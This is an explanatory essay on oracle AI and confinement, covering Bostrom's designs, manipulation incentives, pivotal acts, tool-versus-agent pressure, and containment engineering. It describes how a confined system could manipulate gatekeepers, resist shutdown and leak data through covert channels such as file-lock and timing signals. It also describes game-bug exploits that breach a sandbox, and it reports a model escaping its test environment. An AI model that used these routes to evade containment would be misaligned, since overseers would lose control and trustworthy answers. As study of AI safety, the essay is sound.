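# Oracle AI: confining a powerful AI system and getting research from it that can be trusted

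## What an oracle AI is and why anyone would confine one

An oracle AI is a powerful AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Nothing else it does should have an effect beyond the computers it runs on. The physical, software and procedural limits that enforce this are called its box, and writers on the subject use "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" more or less interchangeably. Answers leave the box through the answer channel, which might be a text screen or a program that accepts a single number. They usually go to a gatekeeper, a person who reads them and could release the system or act on its behalf.

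The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted a good deal of the argument about oracles, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most of that argument concerns superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, but the definition of an oracle also covers much simpler systems. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on oracles, lists the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle because it is superhuman at arithmetic and only answers questions. Oracles become a problem when they are general. Anyone who can build a machine that answers any question well can probably also build a generally capable AI, so an oracle of the kind discussed here is a general AI under restriction.

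### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the oracle with two other designs. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts in the world to pursue its own goals, which may be broad and very long-range. If a bank were in trouble, an oracle would give the probability that it fails when someone asked. A genie ordered to rescue the bank would find a buyer, move the money and stop. A sovereign in charge of financial stability might start before anyone else noticed a problem, and it would then carry on to the next bank.

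According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thinks each of these designs could more or less imitate the others. An oracle that gives step-by-step instructions to an obedient reader does a genie's work at human speed, and a genie with a vague enough command is hard to tell from a sovereign. The designs differ mainly in how often people get a say. With an oracle, someone has to decide whether to act on each answer. With a genie, people have a say between commands, and perhaps also before each one is carried out if the genie can describe its plan in advance. *Superintelligence 15* is doubtful about such previews, because a system that misunderstands what people value, and doesn't know where it is wrong, will probably leave out the detail that would have alarmed them.

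Bostrom also sees little point in tightly confining a genie, because people willing to do that might as well remove its means of acting and ask it for blueprints, which would make it an oracle. But he does not consider an oracle the safest choice in every respect. Even an oracle that works exactly as its builders intended will serve whoever gets to ask the questions, and that may be one person with bad plans.

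### Why confinement appeals

The case for confining an AI system rests on doubt about its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, making a system more capable does not by itself make its goals any better, and builders who cannot verify the goals need some other protection. Confinement seems to offer protection without first solving the harder problem of the system's goals. A system with flawed goals might still give useful answers if it can do nothing else. Confinement also limits a question-answering system less than it would limit many others, since such a system can do much of its work without touching the outside world, while a confined delivery robot is useless.

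The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, rejected the idea that an oracle would need no goals because it would "just answer questions". He argued that producing a superhuman answer takes powerful optimisation, because the system has to decide what to learn and how to reason, and has to pick one good answer out of an enormous space of bad ones. A person who glances at a watch and says "half past seven" seems to have no goal only because the machinery that produced the answer is out of sight. The argument shows that something must steer the search for answers. It is less clear that whatever steers the search must also amount to a goal about the world outside the box, and much of the hope for safe oracles rests on the possibility that it need not.

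Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with harmless-looking goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately counteract the tendency. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few things help with nearly all of them. This would include an oracle that has goals, since more computing power would improve its answers and being switched off would stop it from answering. The LessWrong wiki gives the extreme case of an oracle that works out that it could answer more accurately if it turned all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process.

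Philosophers disagree about how much instrumental convergence predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a formal model and found at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He also found that ranking an agent's options by how much power they bring sometimes requires substantial knowledge of the agent's goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical. It examines the leading defences of the thesis, including an informal argument from misaligned goals and a family of mathematical theorems, and concludes that none supports a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

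Someone can decide whether to build a box without resolving this disagreement, because a box is a kind of insurance, and it is sensible to insure against unlikely events. Tarsney does find, however, that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A well-confined system has no such chance. The thesis therefore gives less reason to expect that system to seek power, though it gives no reason to expect honest answers.

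### From sealed hardware to *Thinking inside the box*

The engineering problem of confining a program is older than the worry about superintelligence. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces it to the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to run an untrusted program so that it could pass information only to the program that called it. Lampson was concerned with data leaks, and the later debate added the possibility that the program is smarter than the people guarding it.

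By the early 2000s, the usual proposal on internet mailing lists was to build an AI in sealed hardware and keep it there until it convinced its makers that it was friendly. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in a mailing-list post that such a system could influence the minds of the people around it even if every physical and digital precaution held. He supported this with role-plays in which he played the AI, though he described their results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He repeated the point in a later essay, writing that "human beings are not secure systems".

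In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether a "leakproof" singularity was possible. The singularity is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors, and Chalmers imagined it taking place inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape. He concluded that a perfect seal is impossible or at least pointless, because people must observe the system to get anything from it, and doing so lets information out that begins to affect them. He also wanted to stop information from going in, because a system that has read human texts can model human readers. Large language models learn from human text, so this protection is lost before anyone tries to confine them. Chalmers still thought virtual worlds were worthwhile for early systems, as an imperfect measure that would give people some time to observe those systems.

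Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to formalize this problem and address it with a security protocol. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the system. In his later essay, he called long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers "a little more time".

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracle AI at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to think that AI will stop at the human level. A system far above it would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. Making such systems safe in general had proved considerably harder than people expected, so they asked whether a narrower design could be made safe. They considered physical security, ways to measure the accuracy of an oracle's answers, and the problem of programming a system to do nothing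 except answer. They found difficulties in every area, many of them because an oracle could exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people who talk to it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. They based this conclusion on analysis alone, because nobody had such a system to test in 2012.

In late 2026, AI companies run their research models as agents, which plan work over many steps, write and execute code, and call outside tools. Most of these systems are only loosely confined, and few are oracles in the strict sense. *Superintelligence 15* anticipated one reason in 2014: if people must consent to each step, the work may go too slowly to compete with systems that need no consent.

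### Ability and incentive

Even a box with no leaks must let the oracle's answers out, because they are the reason for building it. People then believe those answers and act on them. If the system's goal depends on anything those people can change, it has a reason to choose its answers for their effects. Bostrom describes an oracle that answers in ways that subtly lead people to advance its hidden agenda, and a perfect box would not prevent this.

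Confining a system limits what it can do, but its incentives depend on how it is rewarded. Here *A* is the set of answers that the channel can carry, and *R*(*a*, *w*) is the reward that answer *a* earns if the world afterwards is in state *w*. A system that is good at getting reward will choose the answer in *A* with the highest expected value of *R*(*a*, *w*), taking into account how *a* itself changes *w* once people read it. The builders of the box can shrink *A* to a short list, or to a yes or no, and each cut leaves the system fewer ways to steer a reader, but it will still choose the remaining answer with the highest expected reward.

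Whether the best-paid answer is also the honest one depends on *R*. If the reward depends only on the answer and on facts already settled before anyone reads it, influence over readers earns nothing. Suppose instead that it depends on whether the reader is pleased, or comes back with more questions, or leaves the machine switched on. All of these lie within the reader's power, and an answer that moves the reader can then beat one that is merely true. (Training does not guarantee that a system will pursue the reward its builders wrote down. If it has come to pursue something else, *R* should stand for that.)

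As a partial remedy for manipulation, Bostrom suggests running several oracles with different code and comparing their answers for signs that one of them is hiding something. This safeguard limits each oracle's ability to manipulate people undetected but leaves its reasons for doing so unchanged.

One proposal is to put the whole restriction into the goal, by rewarding the system for having no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that no system could literally meet this goal. Even the moving head of a computer's hard drive has mass, and its gravity shifts things outside the room by tiny amounts that chaotic physics can magnify. If the goal attaches an infinite penalty to any stray effect, every option carries that penalty and the system has no basis for choosing between them. The builders would need to specify which effects count, and what it means to answer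 a question as the questioner meant it. A machine can't simply find either definition in nature. Yudkowsky concluded that giving an oracle this goal was a large technical problem in its own right, which people had mistaken for a way around the technical problems. He did not claim that nobody could build an oracle.

A bad incentive becomes more dangerous as the AI becomes able to do more. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an oracle whose reward grows with the number of questions it answers. If it could act freely in the world, it would fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions. The most it could do from inside a good box is write answers that make its readers come back with more questions.

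### A theorem, a bank and a stronger AI

How much the incentive matters varies enormously with the request. Imagine one confined system and three people who want something from it.

A mathematician might state a theorem in a formal language and ask an oracle AI for a proof that a program can check step by step. The proof's validity depends on logic, not on any reader's opinion, and the proof can go straight to the checking program, which can't be emotionally manipulated. If the AI's reward depends only on the program's verdict, and the checker has no faults to exploit, the proofs that earn a reward are very nearly the same as the valid ones.

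Even a system confined to answering with one number can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a particular bank is to fail in the next ninety days. The bank has a one in ten chance of failing if nobody raises an alarm, but news of an alarming forecast would make its depositors rush to withdraw their money. A forecast of 99 per cent could then cause the failure it predicts, and a system rewarded for accuracy would score better with it than with an honest forecast of 10 per cent. A forecast can also prevent the failure it predicts. If the regulator takes a justified warning seriously and props up the bank, the warning counts as a mistake.

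An AI company might ask an oracle how to align a stronger AI, that is, how to make it pursue what people intend. The answer would run to many pages, and the people judging it would be asking because they don't know how to do this themselves. If they accept the method, they will use it to build something, possibly an unconfined successor, so a hidden flaw could cause harm far from the oracle that wrote it. This request also has the largest potential benefit, and some of the hopes for a pivotal act, an action that decisively and lastingly improves humanity's prospects, depend on it. Yudkowsky doubted that an oracle could make the problem easier. He argued that an oracle able to give correct code for an AI that always does the right thing must already contain a solution to what "right" means. His objection is strongest against such broad requests. A company could instead ask for something much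 smaller, such as a test that catches one known kind of deception, and try it on models deliberately trained to deceive.

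## Choosing a task that is useful enough and can be specified

An oracle is safer to use when people ask it for less. Asking for a test for one known kind of deception is safer than asking for a complete method for aligning a stronger AI, and asking for a proof of a single theorem is safer still. Yudkowsky thinks that any request small enough to be safe would produce an answer that doesn't help with the danger that led people to build the oracle. If he is right, the builders need a task powerful enough to matter and a way to specify it exactly to the system.

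### The case against modest tasks

Much of the argument comes from a long online conversation in 2021, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard it would be to align powerful AI. (Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was the more hopeful of the two.) Yudkowsky restated it a year later in an essay called *AGI Ruin*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

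1. Soon after one group can build an AI powerful enough to destroy the world, other groups will be able to do it too. Yudkowsky guessed that the leaders would have between three months and two years.
2. Unless something stops them, one of those groups will run such an AI without having made it safe, and it will kill everyone.
3. To prevent this, someone has to use an early AI for an act that stops all the other groups.
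4. People have no way of doing that unaided, or they could do it today. So the AI has to work out something that people could not.
5. An AI that can work out something so powerful could also do enormous damage if its goals were wrong.

Yudkowsky concludes that any AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone is too weak to prevent the catastrophe. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes his short version in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022): "There are no pivotal weak acts." Yudkowsky's conclusion still allows for a strong AI that is safe because of its design. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down if its operators stop maintaining the properties that keep it stable.

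His usual example of a sufficient act is to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, by releasing self-replicating nanomachines into the open air. He uses it only to indicate how much power he thinks an act would need. He doesn't recommend it, because the machines would have to cope with far too many details of the outside world. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind, which he did not name, but that it was just as far outside acceptable politics. His bar for safety is also low, and his colleague Nate Soares adopts the same one in *A central AI alignment problem*, where he is happy to call an AGI safe if it has less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

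A weak AI might help people do things they can't already do, even if it has no skill that people lack. It might finish in a week what would take ten thousand skilled people a decade, such as searching the world's software for security holes. Yudkowsky answers that the other groups building AI don't want to be stopped, and are about as capable as the group trying to stop them. That seems right if the AI is used to attack rivals, who would defend themselves with similar tools. It is a weaker objection to uses that rivals would welcome, such as making software safer, although safer software would not by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

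Ngo argued mainly against the last step, from useful power to dangerous power. Yudkowsky had compared it to driving. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the skills are nearly the same, and he thinks the skills behind deep scientific work and taking over the world overlap in much the same way. Ngo replied that human brains evolved to survive and to compete for power in tribes, and hardly at all to do science. A system trained mainly on science might therefore get very good at it long before it got good at seizing power.

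Yudkowsky conceded it was plausible that a theorem prover could become superhuman without becoming much of an agent, and he said he would switch to that line of research at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world. AI systems have since made dramatic progress in mathematics without the disaster Ngo had asked about. But general-purpose models did much of that work, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky had been discussing narrow provers. The progress is therefore some evidence that people can get superhuman mathematics from a broad system and stay in control of it, at least at present levels of ability. It doesn't much help us judge whether any theorem would be enough to stop the other groups.

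### How strict the definition is

Yudkowsky defined a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He called the term "guarded" because he expected people to be tempted to stretch its meaning and wanted them not to, but they did. According to the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread quickly after the 2021 conversations came out, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

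The official meaning of "pivotal" has also changed. It used to cover disasters as well as good outcomes, so an AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips would have counted as a pivotal event. By late 2021 Yudkowsky's circle used it only for good outcomes, because they often needed a word for an action that would secure one and had no other.

An act can be pivotal without solving the whole problem. One standard example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have half a million researcher-years to spend on it for every year that passed outside, an advantage nobody else would have. A paper on how robot lorries affect employment doesn't count, even if someone can argue indirectly that unemployment might worsen an arms race. Raising the chance of a good future from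 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

Some people apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that a delay counts only with a plan for using it. If someone has a project that will secure the future as long as humanity survives another six years, a six-year delay is enough. Otherwise the delay must last as long as the remaining work takes, and nobody knows how long that is.

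The strict definition of "pivotal" guards against researchers picking a comfortable project and then convincing themselves that it might save the world. But it is a poor rule for deciding what to ask an oracle. With more than eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives in expectation. A task that achieves this is worth doing even if it isn't pivotal, as long as researchers don't assume it has dealt with the other groups.

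### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky's test case for specifying a task is deliberately pointless. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not molecules, and then do nothing else. Soares explains the purpose of each part. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes a very capable system. If the system makes strawberries rather than something else, its builders have managed to direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is either corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and switch it off, or unusually good at understanding what people mean by doing nothing.

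The builders first have to convey the goal to the AI. In *Goal-concept identification* (2016), Yudkowsky describes the problem of conveying a request like "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". He treats this as separate from questions such as how to stop the AI from mugging somebody who has a strawberry. Conveying the request is hard even with reward training, because the rewards depend on some measurement. A plastic strawberry can look real on camera. If the builders add a microscope, the system gets the same reward for fooling the microscope. Yudkowsky's general point is that nobody knows how to write a rule for approving a camera's pictures such that only a safe world could produce an approved picture.

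Even if the system understands what a strawberry is, it has to get atoms and energy from somewhere, so a ban on all side effects would rule out the task. The builders have to say which effects are acceptable and how large they may be. Critics of the test object that its wording, "nothing else", doesn't set clear limits when the work may require the AI to invent new technology.

Getting the system to stop is a separate difficulty, which a limit on side effects may not solve. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 if both strawberries are on the plate, and after making them it estimates a 99 per cent probability that they are there. A second camera would raise that probability to 99.5 per cent and the expected reward by 0.005, so the system installs the camera. The builders could subtract a penalty of *k* for each unit of disturbance to the world. If making the strawberries causes one unit of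 disturbance, *k* has to be below 0.99 or the system will never start. If the camera causes a thousandth of a unit, *k* has to be above 5 to stop the system from installing it. No value of *k* meets both conditions. One extra camera is harmless, but there will then be another small precaution that raises the expected reward by more than the penalty, and preventing people from switching the system off may be one of these precautions.

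Yudkowsky reports that his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried and failed to write down a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. His earlier writing predicted that an AI would by default start looking for ways to prevent shutdown once it knew that it runs on a computer and can't act after the computer is switched off. In the discussion of *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, one participant observes that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to meet these conditions already, and asks whether anyone really expects it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement. This is a fair objection to the predicted threshold, but it is weaker evidence about systems that pursue a goal much more forcefully than Sonnet 4.5 does.

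The strawberry task may also be harder than anything people need. One of Soares's readers pointed out that a well-aligned AI would probably fail it, because 1.8 people die every second and an AI that cared about them would not want to stand idle once the task was done. The same reader doubted that anyone could train a mind to be sophisticated and then have it stop after one job. So the task is more useful for finding which part of a specification is missing than as a test that every useful system must pass.

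An oracle is much easier to stop than other AI systems if its session ends when it prints an answer and its goals don't extend past that point. Its builders still have to convey what a good answer is, and its side effects come through the people who read its answer.

### Asking only for a plan

Ngo suggested avoiding much of this by having the AI write plans for people to look at, and never carry them out. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show. If it chooses the ones people are likely to approve, it is steering towards approval, and a plan can win approval without being any good. If it honestly chooses the plans that would work best, its output is still a sequence of actions selected for the outcome they lead to. He argued that if a plan contains DNA sequences for a laboratory to synthesise, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends them to the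 laboratory itself or a person copies them from the screen into an email.

That last comparison is fair only if the reader types without thinking, and a careful reader might refuse. But Yudkowsky also argues that careful reading would not be enough. A plan worth asking for relies on facts the reader doesn't know, since otherwise the reader could have written it. He imagines showing someone in the thirteenth century an accurate design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know. They could miss a harmful feature for the same reason. On this view, asking for a plan replaces the problem of controlling an AI's actions with the problem of judging a document that no one fully understands, which may be no easier.

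The medieval reader could still test the air conditioner by building one in a shed and checking whether it cools the air. People routinely trust things they can't derive from first principles, such as many medicines, because somebody tried them on a small scale first. Small trials work for plans whose parts people can test separately and whose failures they can survive. They don't work for a plan whose first full trial is also its real use, and stopping every AI project in the world seems to be such a plan.

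Ngo suggested a planner that works on hypothetical situations and has no goals concerning the actual world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was coherent and might be noticeably less dangerous. However, he thought training might not produce one, and he warned that it would become dangerous, with no internal changes, if someone gave it a description of the real world. Ngo also wanted to restrict plans to their broad outline, so that they had less room for details that worked against whoever carried them out. But an outline would leave more of the hard work to the reader.

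The conversation also produced a rough scale of how dangerous different requests are, which may be more useful to someone running an oracle than the verdict on plans in general. Mathematics is at the safe end, because the system does not have to model the physical world. Analysing data that someone else has collected is more dangerous, because the system has to form hypotheses about the world. Designing new experiments is more dangerous still, because the system must look for actions that have particular consequences. Yudkowsky repeated his usual objection that he knew of no pivotal act that used only the abilities at the safer end.

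### Three criteria, three requests

If Yudkowsky is right about this, people need a task that is unusually safe for its power. Yudkowsky and alexei, in *Relevant limited AI*, pose this as an open problem. They want a task that would make great progress on the larger danger and that also meets at least one of these criteria:

- It is exceptionally easy to state as a goal, so that the system is unlikely to find some unintended way of satisfying it.
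- An AI can do it with a known algorithm and without improving itself, which removes the worry that its goals will change as it does so.
- It leaves the AI so few options that people can foresee everything it might do, and yet those options include a trustworthy solution that people could not have found otherwise.

Meeting one criterion removes only one family of problems. An easily stated goal, for instance, helps only if somebody has also found a reliable way to limit side effects. Here is how the mathematician's theorem, the regulator's bank and the company's stronger AI come out:

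| Request | Easy to state? | Known algorithm, no self-improvement? | Few options? | Great progress on the larger danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Yes: the checker accepts the proof | Plausibly | Yes, if only the checker's verdict leaves the box | No known theorem would do it |
| Forecast a bank failure | Only partly: the forecast can change the outcome | Yes, for an ordinary statistical model | Yes: one number | No |
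| Align a stronger AI | No: the company can't yet recognise a right answer | Probably not | No: many pages of text | Yes, if the answer is right |

Proving theorems is the safest of these tasks. Yudkowsky and alexei discuss a provability oracle, an AI whose proofs go to a checker that reports only whether they are valid, and they accept that people might be able to contain it. They object that nobody has described a plan for saving the world that needs only knowledge of which theorems are provable. They add that humanity lacks the coordination to keep an agreement to build only this kind of AI.

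The bank example shows that a question with a small answer can still have a goal that is hard to state. The regulator wants a forecast that is accurate and does no harm, but a reward for accuracy doesn't account for harm. The request does well on the other two criteria and would be worth making if the regulator could fix the reward, although it would do nothing about dangerous AI.

The alignment request could make the most difference, but as it stands it meets none of the criteria. Yudkowsky also thinks it is the wrong place to start, because it needs an AI that is good at writing AI code and modelling human psychology, both of which he considers more dangerous than engineering nanomachines. The narrower request, for a test that catches one known kind of deception, meets the criteria better. Its goal is nearly as clear as that of proving a theorem, though a test that catches deliberately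 planted deception may miss deception that arises on its own.

Current language models complicate the middle column for every request. They usually don't rewrite themselves while answering, but their builders don't really know what algorithm the models have learned. If "known" means that people understand the algorithm, a company that uses a language model has given up this criterion, even for the bank forecast.

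### Does one group have to do it alone?

The last column of the table assumes that a single AI has to make the decisive difference. Critch disputes this in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022). He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that unsafe projects would probably appear if the world let them, but he denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He thinks the argument for such a forcible act wrongly assumes that the group must do everything itself. In his view, a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

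He also thinks that merely intending such an act does harm years before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the team grows, they will also start to distrust each other. When staff leave and talk, competitors learn of the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and race harder. If the laboratory gets a powerful system first, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop it or prepare a defence. Critch objects to AI companies planning to build a means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but not to humanity having one.

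In the follow-up, Critch proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines much better security across the whole internet with a network of devices that can disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts separately. People could then watch each piece work before adding the next. He says a pivotal process is safer and more practical than a pivotal act, though he does not predict that humanity will manage one.

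Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary. Another commenter thought the devices would amount to missiles, so a false alarm would mean firing one, possibly into China or Russia.

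The replies to Critch's first post were mostly about whether outsiders would help. Several people brought up gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world still has not banned it, although governments have had both regulatory ideas and alarming demonstrations. One commenter claimed that a single group acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility it would provoke, and complained that Critch never compared the two approaches. Critch answered that nobody can assess the act separately from the years of intending it. Neither of them gave supporting figures. The history of gain-of-function research is evidence against easy optimism about regulation, but it can't support an estimate of several orders of magnitude.

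I think the most damaging objection to the lone act came from someone who asked what would happen the day after. Every government would regard the company as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. To make the result last, the company would need to be able to defeat every army and perhaps govern the world. An AI that could do that safely would not be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. If so, a single act may not offer the shortcut that made people want a limited AI.

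The requests worth making to an oracle depend on whether the aim is an act or a process. Critch's process doesn't require one answer that settles everything. Proofs that widely used software has no exploitable faults would contribute to his immune system, and a mathematician's oracle could supply them. If there were a reliable test for deception, a regulator could require its use. The guarded definition was meant to exclude results like these, which would each be one input among many, but a process is made up of such inputs.

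Some people would drop the concept altogether. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the definition argued that it replaces a complicated problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. He gave the example of nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, and only rarely by one heroic act. Someone replied that AGI is new enough for the usual pattern to be a poor guide, and that people who avoid naming a decisive step often avoid planning at all. Both points can be true, since it is reasonable to demand lasting safety from a set of measures but not from each measure alone. Someone choosing a task for an oracle should be able to say what larger effort the answer would serve and who else is working on that effort.

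### Tools that become agents

Even a well-chosen task may lose out to competition. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. He argued that a very powerful AI could likewise compute which action would best serve some purpose and report the result. An oracle is similar, though Karnofsky hoped that a tool would need no confinement because it would not be trying to do anything.

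The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents on both price and intelligence. One reason is the delay whenever a person has to approve a step. The other is that acting helps a system think. A system that can run a program, look at the result and decide what to try next will solve problems that a system limited to a single pass over the data it was given cannot. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses everything its owner has, that plan may be to put the AI in charge, because the AI is one of the most useful things the owner has.

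AI companies now commonly use agents, so Gwern's prediction about competition looks right. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that companies make their models more agentic because users want it and it is profitable. It also argues that companies couldn't keep their models docile even if they tried, since training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

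None of this shows that a tool would be useless or unsafe. Users choose agents mostly for work where speed is valuable and mistakes do little harm. The same model can often be a tool or an agent, depending on what people connect it to, and programmers seem to have connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of getting access in 2020. People can also disconnect a model, but the spread of agents shows that they usually have reasons not to.

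The three requests differ in how much pressure they create to let the system act without a person in between. The mathematician loses almost nothing by confining the system, because a program checks the answer. The regulator would want to decide what to do about the bank even if the system were not confined. The AI company needs hundreds of experiments, and each would have to wait for a person to read a proposal and run it, while its competitors let agents do the same work overnight. The company therefore has the strongest commercial reason to let the system run the experiments itself, but a hidden flaw in the answer it requests would also do the most harm.

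## Building the box and choosing who reads the answers

The mathematician, the regulator and the AI company could all start with the same setup, a disconnected computer in a locked room. They need to close every route out of the box except the answer channel, then decide who may read the answers. Engineers have worked on closing these routes since the 1970s. Controlled studies of readers are much newer, and most of their results are discouraging.

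### How a sealed program leaks

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might do its job badly, or it might secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson concentrated on leaks because they usually leave no trace, whereas a customer who gets a wrong output has evidence for a complaint. People who use an oracle may not have that evidence, because a wrong answer to a question that nobody else can solve may look just like a right one.

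Some of his leaks are obvious. The program might store the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file, or send it in a message. It could also hide a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see.

Other leaks use parts of the computer that nobody meant for communication. Suppose the computer won't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open a file to signal a 1 or leave it closed to signal a 0, and a cooperating program outside can read the signal by trying to open the same file. Two more files let each program detect when the other is ready for the next bit. The confined program can also switch between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, which changes how fast everything else on the machine runs. That signal is faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through reliably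 as long as the effect isn't zero. At one bit per second, a leak carries 86,400 bits a day, enough for about 1,800 words of plain text.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. Such a program would be confined if it also called no other program, but nearly every program needs the operating system, so he allowed calls to programs that are either confined themselves or trusted not to leak. He proposed that the customer set in advance what an outsider will observe of the bill and the program's effects on the machine's speed. The operating system then enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. If that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how many bits get out.

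Closing every route by which a program could leak information often reduces performance too much. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the computer scientist Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close the file and billing routes with little loss of performance, but that closing the unintended ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. One remedy would be to show each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, but people using the computer could still time the program with a clock on the wall.

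Lampson's rules apply to an oracle, but they leave out one big risk, that the output could harm the person who reads it. Lampson didn't have to address this because his customer wants the program's output and has no reason to fear it.

### The layers and what each one assumes

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wanted a container for testing AI systems whose abilities nobody knows yet. The tests are meant to show whether a system is dangerous, but running them may be dangerous too.

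One of their examples is an AI trained to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, and an AI could use these to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the game's score field. If the software around the game stores scores in a bigger field, the AI can raise its score further by breaking into that software. If its reward goes up each time it gets through a barrier, it might end up running code directly on the server without ever having had escape as a goal.

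How much isolation a project will accept depends on what it costs. Babcock and his co-authors call a measure light if it is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the work, and heavy if it severely limits what the AI is good for. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, give examples of each:

| Cost | Examples |
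|---|---|
| Light | Firewalls, software sandboxes, a filter on the data the system receives |
| Medium | No information about the researchers carried over between runs; a second team supervising in real time, tested with drills; specialised hardware |
| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; running the AI entirely on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

They expected competing laboratories to refuse heavy measures, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind.

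The physical layer is usually an air gap: no cable or radio link connects the computer to any other network. This works only if staff don't quietly add a connection when they need to move a large file, and nobody outside can pick up the machine's electrical emissions. An air gap also doesn't stop the system from altering its own test results, or from changing the hardware so that something survives until the next test.

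The software layer includes programming languages that restrict what code can do, operating-system sandboxes that block most requests, and virtual machines, which simulate a whole computer inside another one. All of them are secure only if the software enforcing the limits has no exploitable faults. Babcock and his co-authors found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation tool they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They also worried about graphics processors, which AI systems depend on and which need unusually deep access to the machine. Their survey is nearly ten years old, so its list of faults is out of date, but AI has become much better at programming since then, which makes it riskier to rely on any one tool.

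Their answer was to combine tools of different kinds, with alarms in the outer layers, where a system that had broken an inner layer would struggle to disable them. Suppose each of three layers has a one in ten chance of containing a flaw the system can exploit. If the flaws are unrelated, all three layers fail together one time in a thousand. A 2 per cent chance of one flaw that opens all three, such as a fault in the processor they share, raises the total risk to about 2.1 per cent, and a fourth layer on the same processor would hardly reduce it.

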